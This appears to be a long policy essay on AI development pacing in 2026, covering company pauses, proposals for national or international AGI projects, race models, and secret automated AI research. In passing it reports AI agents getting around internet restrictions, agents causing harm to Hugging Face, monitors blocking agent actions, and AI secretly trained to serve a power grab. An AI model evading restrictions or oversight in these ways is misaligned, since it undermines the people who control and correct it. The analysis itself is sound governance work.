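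Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It continued to release products, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out just days after Amodei called for the industry to pace itself.

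Other companies kept releasing models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August, the same month as OpenAI's first pause and the release of GLM-5.3. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after OpenAI's second pause had begun, though it restricted access at first. These releases are poor evidence that anyone took advantage of the pauses, because the developers must have done most of the work beforehand. For the same reason, OpenAI's launch of Astra right after a pause does not show that the pause did not set OpenAI back.

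The shared trend model gives a rough estimate of how long a pause delays a capability. If the leading company is L months ahead of the next and pauses for d months, the delay is the smaller of d and L. A company with a two-month lead that pauses for two weeks delays the capability by two weeks. If it pauses for six months, the delay is only two months, because the next company reaches the capability first.

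By this estimate, OpenAI's August pause delayed the frontier by two weeks at most, and by less if staff used the time to prepare later runs or moved the chips to other work. No existing measure could detect an effect that small. Epoch AI's confidence interval for how far Mythos was ahead of the trend is ten months wide, and AISI had just cut its estimate of the doubling time almost in half. The September pause was broader, but developers can keep releasing models that were already finished or nearly finished, so a gap in training can go unnoticed for months. Even if progress slowed late in 2026, an analyst would have to separate the pauses' effect from ordinary variation and from rivals' responses.

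### The argument over pausing alone

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

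This makes sense if a pause is meant to delay the capability everywhere, since a company without a lead can't do that alone. But a developer may also need to pause because it can't control its own system. OpenAI's agents would have been just as dangerous to Hugging Face if another company had been two months ahead. In such a case, pausing prevents harm from that system, whether or not it changes when somebody builds another. A rule based on the size of the company's lead undervalues that benefit, and the company has an interest in judging its lead to be small.

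In September, Amodei argued for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by an industry agreement on the pace of progress and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Audits may make each company safer, but they don't by themselves slow AI development.

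The February policy and the September essay both assume that a company can achieve little by slowing down alone. But if a company in the lead also speeds up the others, as Amodei acknowledged in November, its pause could delay the field by more than its lead. The February policy doesn't seem to take this argument for pausing alone into account. The argument applies mainly to a company that also stops publishing and selling its newest work, because rivals can still learn what to aim for from products that stay on sale.

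Controls in one country have the same limit as a pause by one company. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5, to US citizens. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai must have had its model ready before the order, so the timing was probably a coincidence, but customers who lost access could immediately switch to another capable model.

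If every American company stopped and Chinese developers continued as before, the lag estimates imply that the next advance in cyber capability would appear about four to seven months late. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on American research or on distillation, because they would slow down too. Gaining the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require either that this dependence be strong or that China agree to slow down as well.

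## A single national or international project

Besides restricting or auditing AI companies, one government could merge its country's companies into a single project, or several governments could run a joint laboratory and ban everyone else from competing with it. The national project would probably make dangerous capabilities appear sooner, and the international one would probably delay them, though either plan could easily go wrong.

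### The proposals

The best-known national proposal is the first of the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The Commission, an advisory body, asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as a system that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Congress would provide money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts government orders for them ahead of all others.

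The recommendation doesn't call for secrecy, a central site or a merger, so private companies could carry out all of it under contract. It also seems to have had little preparation. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* criticizes it for reading like an insertion, because "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" apparently appear nowhere else in the 800-page report.

Other Americans expect or want the government to go further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and says the stakes are too high to leave things as they are. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would start considering around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

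In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made an influential case against such a project. They picture a compound in the American desert that China could easily see by satellite. China would fear that the United States would dominate it and that the Americans would lose control of their AI, so it would try to disable the project before completion. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, openly hack the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

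The desert compound is Hendrycks and colleagues' own addition to the Commission's plan. It is also uncertain whether rivals would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a better precedent for their argument. Secret, deniable sabotage seems much more likely than an air raid.

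In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, keep it highly secure, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere. Companies could still build AI for narrow tasks. The proposal does not include a way to persuade governments to agree to the moratorium.

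Hendrycks and colleagues compare this kind of laboratory to the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected it.

No single national or international project appears to exist as of late 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has left development to private companies, and its September agreement with six of them was voluntary. Rendall and colleagues think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they worry that an American crash programme could change that.

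### How much sooner?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project with enough money and political support could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's training run and 500 times as many as the largest run up to mid-2025. They think this would be about two years earlier than a run of that size would otherwise happen.

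Berg and Ho based their budget on the Apollo programme, which at its peak cost about 0.8% of US GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in today's economy. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share. They assumed three years of Apollo-level spending, with 80% going to hardware that gives 30% more compute per dollar each year. A 100-day training run, with chips working at 40% of their top speed, would then perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

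They also projected that by then the whole country would have Nvidia chips equivalent to 27 million H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. Together, these chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

Government money accounts for little of this speed-up because, according to Berg and Ho, American companies were already on course to spend about as much on Nvidia's hardware. Merging the companies would give the project four or five times as much compute as the largest of them has, equal to about a year of growth at the usual rate. Most of the other year of the speed-up comes from using a larger share of the chips for a single run. If the run needed nearly all the country's AI chips, commercial AI services would largely have to stop for over three months.

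Electricity may also be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, and note that gas-fired plants with a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts are already planned for 2027. But their figure seems to assume that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its maximum power. Chips usually draw much more than that while they wait for data. At full power, the chips would need about 18.5 gigawatts, over twice the capacity of the planned plants.

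Even if the project could get the chips and power to jump two years ahead in compute, it would gain less than two years of progress. Compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so two years' growth is a factor of 16. Algorithms also improve by about 2.5 times a year, according to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Together, these normally produce about a tenfold gain each year, so a 16-fold jump in compute alone equals about 14 months of progress.

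Secrecy would take away some of those months. If it slowed the project's work on algorithms by 30%, as much as isolation slowed the wartime biochemists, the project would lose about four months over three years.

Setting up the project could easily take the remaining ten months. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and foreigners seldom qualify for one. Hendrycks and colleagues say a large fraction of the top researchers for such a project would have to be Chinese nationals. Berg and Ho warn that developers need smaller trial runs before a very large run, and that these take time however much money is available. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, might persuade the US government to start a national project, but it would also cut off the supply of those chips.

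Berg and Ho did their calculation in July 2025. A project that began in late 2026 couldn't accumulate three years' worth of chips by the end of 2027, though it could take over chips that companies had already bought.

The Manhattan Project is a misleading guide to how much a national AI project would speed up a new capability. It brought the atomic bomb forward by at least five years because nobody else would have paid for one so soon. AI companies already spend money on that scale, so a national project would probably bring a new capability forward by less than a year, and a badly run one would delay it.

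An international laboratory would take longer to set up. Louis de Broglie proposed a European physics laboratory in December 1949, and the treaty that created CERN took effect almost five years later. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1985 to work on a joint fusion reactor, which became ITER. The partners didn't sign the treaty until 2006 and are still building the reactor.

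If governments founded such a laboratory and let companies carry on, the companies would probably reach each new capability first. MAGIC would affect the date mainly through its ban on everyone else. If the ban held, MAGIC's members could choose when, or whether, to develop the next capability, which would give them far more influence over the date than any company has. If one large country stayed outside, the delay could last only until that country caught up.

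### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers how a merger would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and says it is unsure of the answer.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than it might seem, because teams inside the project might race one another and regulation could slow separate companies anyway. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

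The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. If pooled compute gave the United States a longer lead, it would have time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the technology or blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it hard to stop while they were winning.

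Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the argument that countries should race because they face a prisoner's dilemma. In that argument, each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, and that one country's decision influences the other's. A national project meant to win a race could therefore prompt another country to start racing.

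The project's lead might not last either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But the American companies were selling their products and publishing some of their research then. A secret project might keep its lead longer, unless somebody stole its model.

A single project would be harder to steal from in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and could get more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, so rivals would attack it sooner and more seriously. If it were larger than all the companies combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger would protect models better against weaker attackers than against China, which has the resources to keep trying. It also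 sees no reason why the government couldn't protect several companies.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitors with the skill to expose wrongdoing, no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the government. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country, perhaps with AI secretly trained to be loyal to them. The government could limit the project to training base models and testing their safety, and let many companies adapt and sell the models, but a project that became powerful enough could ignore these limits.

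Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on how the dangers compare, and the authors put the chance of doom from AI escaping human control below 10%, lower than many others do.

People who worry more about loss of control do not necessarily favour a merger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that AI companies are likely to cause human extinction unless governments act. It rates the risk of losing control as high under both a US national project and light regulation of companies. It argues that a national project would reduce misuse but increase the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. It instead favours an international halt to the most advanced AI work.

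### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, so a winner at 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

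A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if a disaster happens. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have an enmity of 1. On a scale from 0 to 2, Alder's capability is 1.6 and Birch's is 1.3. If both companies know both numbers, Birch can drop all its precautions and score 1.3. To stay ahead, Alder must limit its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

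If each company knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. Alder then chooses 0.8 and still wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If neither company knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because reducing safety would add more risk than the better chance of winning is worth.

Knowing the numbers can also reduce the risk. If Birch's capability were only 0.5, Alder would know that it could win with full safety. Without that knowledge, it would still choose a safety level of 0.8. But close races are common enough in this example that knowing the numbers raises the risk on average.

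With n teams and a maximum capability of m, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of m/(ne). A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses c/(1 + e(n − 1)). If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by e. No level can exceed 1. With m = 2, the average chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
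|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

More teams or more enmity between them raises the risk. *Racing to the precipice* reports that these effects are worst when taking risks matters more than skill (a small m).

Merging American companies into one national project could raise the risk if it made the rivalry with China more hostile. In the model, fewer teams means less risk, other things equal, and a single team in the world would have no reason to cut corners, but an American merger would still leave China as a competitor. If two American companies and one Chinese company compete with an enmity of 0.5 and publicly known capabilities, the risk is 32%. If the American companies merge and the rivalry becomes a national contest with an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 42%. This assumes the merged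 team is no more capable than an ordinary one. A much stronger team would usually have a longer lead and could be safer.

In an online discussion titled *AI arms race*, readers of the paper objected that systems may need some kinds of safety to work at all in the real world. One reader suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model also allows only one race and one chance of disaster, whereas in practice a developer can learn from small accidents.

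The result about information also assumes, less obviously, that a team that knows nothing about its rivals still knows the true odds, so it never panics. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb programme that turned out to be tiny. If its leaders had known how far behind Germany was, they would have had less reason to hurry. A secret national project could likewise frighten rivals into hurrying.

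### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, asked which parts of their work AI developers should share. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, and that sharing safety methods and stating a project's goals openly were also likely to be good in the long run. He was more worried about sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities, because this could help rivals catch up. Developers in a close race may be unable to win if they use any safety method that slows them down or limits their system's performance.

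He added that the answer may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today have a lot to gain if faster progress brings cures and wealth sooner, because many of them would otherwise die before these arrive. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live would accept a delay of some years for a small improvement in safety.

Some people want openness because they see a leader with a comfortable lead as the danger. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and decide its values. Sharing safety methods while hiding everything else may be difficult, because outsiders can't judge whether a method works without access to the system it is supposed to make safe.

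Recent experience suggests that hiding methods does less to preserve a lead than Bostrom's argument requires. OpenAI hid how o1 worked, and two Chinese companies matched much of its performance in about four months. A government could hide more than OpenAI did, including the system's existence, but only if outsiders didn't notice the project.

### Could a project be hidden?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and they are surely right about a project of the size Berg and Ho describe. Such a project would use more electricity than New York City. It would also use most of the country's AI chips, which only a few companies know how to make. Hundreds of well-known researchers would change jobs and stop publishing, and foreign governments would notice at least as quickly as Flyorov noticed the missing physics papers.

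Detecting a project is useful only if there is still time to respond. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months. If training then took 100 days, a rival that spotted the first construction work would have a little over seven months before the model was finished.

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to check whether a country was keeping an agreement on AI. Satellite images, electricity use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers can all provide some evidence without the country's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers require its cooperation, as do chips that report their location or activity. Hendrycks and colleagues write that measuring signal delays could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify its country.

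None of the methods that work from outside a data centre can show what it is computing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the owner's records. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a banned run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This check would miss undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chip sales from the factory onwards.

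A smaller project would be much easier to hide. One percent of the chips in Berg and Ho's estimate would equal 270,000 H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, seven times as many as the largest training run up to mid-2025 used. They would need roughly 75 to 185 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. A satellite would probably photograph the building, but analysts would have to recognise what it was, and the government could divide the chips among several sites.

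Some dangerous work needs even less computing power. DeepSeek needed only 512 chips to turn its base model into R1. No satellite could distinguish that from ordinary computing, and a new algorithm might leave no physical trace. Barnett and Scher also think AI projects are easy to see now because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on each country seeing enough of its rivals' work to know when to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in. A country that saw only the large data centres might attack a harmless commercial service and miss the dangerous project.

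A government that wanted to avoid attention would therefore do better to pay an existing company than to build a desert compound. The company could do the work in data centres that foreign analysts already know about, with staff who already have reasons not to discuss it.

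## A company that automates its research in secret

So far, people have directed AI research, and rivals have usually caught up with a leading company within months. A company whose AI systems did the research might pull away. It could keep those systems to itself, use them to build better ones and reveal nothing until it was far ahead. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool worked in much the same way. People who worry about this today call it a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly increase AI capability by doing AI research without outsiders knowing.

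### How a three-month lead could grow

The argument's premises are that AI makes AI research much faster, that one company gets such AI before its rivals, and that it uses the AI internally instead of selling it. If so, its rivals continue at the old pace while its lead grows.

Suppose Birch is three months behind Alder when Alder builds an AI system that makes research ten times faster. In the three months Birch needs to build the same system, Alder makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. If the system only doubles the speed, Alder makes six months' worth. The table gives each company's position in months of progress at the old pace, counted from the point where it has the system.

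| Months since Alder built the system | Alder, doubled speed | Birch, doubled speed | Alder, tenfold speed | Birch, tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 60 | 30 |

At tenfold speed, the gap between the companies grows from three months of progress to thirty. But Birch in month 4 is where Alder was in month 1, so it still reaches every level three months after Alder does. If Alder had never existed, each later capability would have emerged three months later, as the shared trend model predicts. During those three months, however, Alder's thirty months of extra progress might let it buy up the supply of chips or break into Birch's computers, and then Birch might never catch up.

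Secrecy has an unusual effect here because the product Alder withholds is also a research tool. Keeping it internal delays Birch's next discovery without speeding up Alder's. If Alder sold the system immediately and Birch could use it freely, both companies would work ten times faster from the start. Birch would then make up the three months of progress it lacks in about nine days, or in six weeks if the system only doubled the speed.

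The sudden jump in speed is a simplification. If AI speeds up research gradually, Birch will already have slightly older tools and be working almost as fast as Alder. The gap between them at any moment is then the progress Alder made in the previous three months.

### How much AI already speeds up research

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

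The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to calculate that the pace of progress had risen to 1.9 times what it had been, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate.

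Estimates have risen quickly. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models.

There are good reasons to doubt the doubling. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also supplied the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,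 research group says* reports that AI companies let METR use their models for free. METR's estimate still deserves more trust than a company's own.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher average estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because the employees put little effort into their answers. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could be moving only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a 12-month project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes six and a half months, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. To make research ten times faster, the company would have to use the same tools for about 98% of the work.

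Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review now limits how fast the work can go.

Anthropic published another measure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

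These figures are self-reported too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic derived them from Slack messages and other internal records, and that it acknowledged there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and speed up very little if the remaining tasks took most of the time.

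People who expect a tenfold speed-up are thinking of AI that replaces researchers instead of assisting them. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A company with AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. But METR's interviews suggest that Anthropic does not have such AI yet, since staff said that research progress still comes mainly from people working with AI rather than from AI working fully autonomously.

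### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

A company could double its research speed once and then stay at that pace. For its lead to keep growing, each improvement in its AI has to make the next one come sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips.

Under their condition, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They set this at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. The second is how much capability a company gains from better algorithms. Models gain about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability each time the efficiency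 of algorithms grows by a factor of 2.7. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort. Given the first two numbers, each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of the actual gain but made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the engineers very likely overestimated their gain.

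By this estimate, the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. To average 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points. But 9% is an average over a period when AI went from helping little to helping a lot, so the most recent points may each have raised productivity by more than that. The twelvefold gain that employees reported in October doesn't settle the question, because they were using newer models that probably scored higher and because METR gave their answers little weight.

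Feedback that is strong enough today could also weaken later. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A company that added a million AI researchers but no chips would have many more ideas than it could test. Other gains are limited too. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, an AI that rewrites it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at, and then the remaining parts limit progress.

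METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

The evidence therefore supports about a twofold speed-up, at one company, on tasks that are easy to measure. At that speed, a three-month lead amounts to six months of progress, which matters commercially but would hardly let one company dominate the others. Nobody has shown a tenfold speed-up, but if the feedback is growing stronger, the 2026 evidence can't rule one out for long.

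### How far ahead the leader would be

The leading companies are close together, at least in the models they sell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes scores from a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top four companies were within 25 points of one another. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI, in fourth place, had 1,481. With a 22-point lead, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek had 1,424 points, so Anthropic's model would win about 61% of comparisons with it.

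Such scores can't be converted directly into months, so Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average is more useful here. The gap between the top closed developers is probably smaller, but some leads have been much longer. DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3. If research ran twice as fast, a 14-month lead would equal 28 months of progress at the old speed.

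A leader also gains little from automated research if its rivals have automated theirs. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much faster OpenAI works, but it suggests that Anthropic isn't alone in relying on AI for research.

Small differences in speed could still add up. If Alder worked at 2 times the old pace and Birch at 1.7 times, Alder would gain 3.6 months of old-pace progress on Birch every year. Unlike in the earlier example, the delay between the two companies' dates would also grow, because Birch would never reach Alder's speed. A company with more chips could keep such an advantage without secrecy, since it could run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas.

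### The models that companies keep to themselves

Companies already use models internally that the public can't. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. METR's report on Anthropic lists three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October, so it had had Model 2 for at least three months when the report came out in November. METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022, which may be the early version of Claude that Amodei says the company held back.

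These dates mean that outsiders see an acceleration late. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual rate. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included. The dates don't show how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, which also have unreleased models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

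Anthropic has disclosed its speed-up but kept the reasons for it secret. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but the example of o1 suggests that hiding a method delays rivals by only a few months once they have seen that it works. Every rival can now learn from METR's report that using AI for research can roughly double the pace, which is a good reason to spend more on it.

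### Could it stay secret?

A company that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion would have some advantages over the Manhattan Project. It would need fewer people, because a small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. These AI workers couldn't talk to journalists, and the company could read everything they wrote and erase their memory. Managers could also reassign staff they didn't trust and use AI to watch for leaks.

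A company can monitor AI workers on this scale. According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Anthropic built the system for safety, but a company could use a similar one to protect secrets. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000 in a month. AI workers are therefore not reliably obedient, and one might reveal a secret without any person intending it. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September and contacted an outside chatbot could have revealed one this way.

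The company might also need customers less, since its best models would be more valuable as researchers than as products. It would still have to pay for chips, which it could do by selling older models, much as Anthropic sold Claude Opus 5.5 while its staff used a better model. But customers may leave if a rival sells a stronger model, and investors who see only the older models may not want to invest billions of dollars more. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a listed company has to tell its shareholders about anything that matters much to its business.

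Data centres are easy to see from space, but seeing them may reveal little about whether a company is automating its research. The company would build most of them before the explosion began, and a building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are used to serve customers or to do research. An analyst might notice that a company had far more chips than it needed to serve its customers, but only with a good estimate of how much computing those customers used.

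Employees are probably the greater risk to secrecy. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A whistleblower would need convincing evidence, because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and might take several weeks to persuade anyone. That could be too late if the explosion lasted only a few months. Foreign intelligence services wouldn't have to persuade the public, and if Chinese spies have penetrated the leading American laboratories, China could learn of an explosion well before most Americans did. It might also steal the model, and the company would then lose its lead while the public still didn't know about the explosion.

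Rivals at the same stage would also be hard to fool. They would know from their own research roughly what was possible, and they would be suspicious if a competitor suddenly stopped releasing better models, as Flyorov was when American physicists stopped publishing. It seems unlikely that a company could hide a long explosion from everyone, but it could probably hide how fast it was moving for a few months. With a tenfold speed-up, that would be enough time to get years ahead.

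### What developers have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger. It doesn't require companies to disclose how much AI is speeding up their research. If AI made research ten times faster, a company could make what used to be thirty months of progress in the three months between summaries.

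Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model mostly begin when it puts the model on the market. The preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

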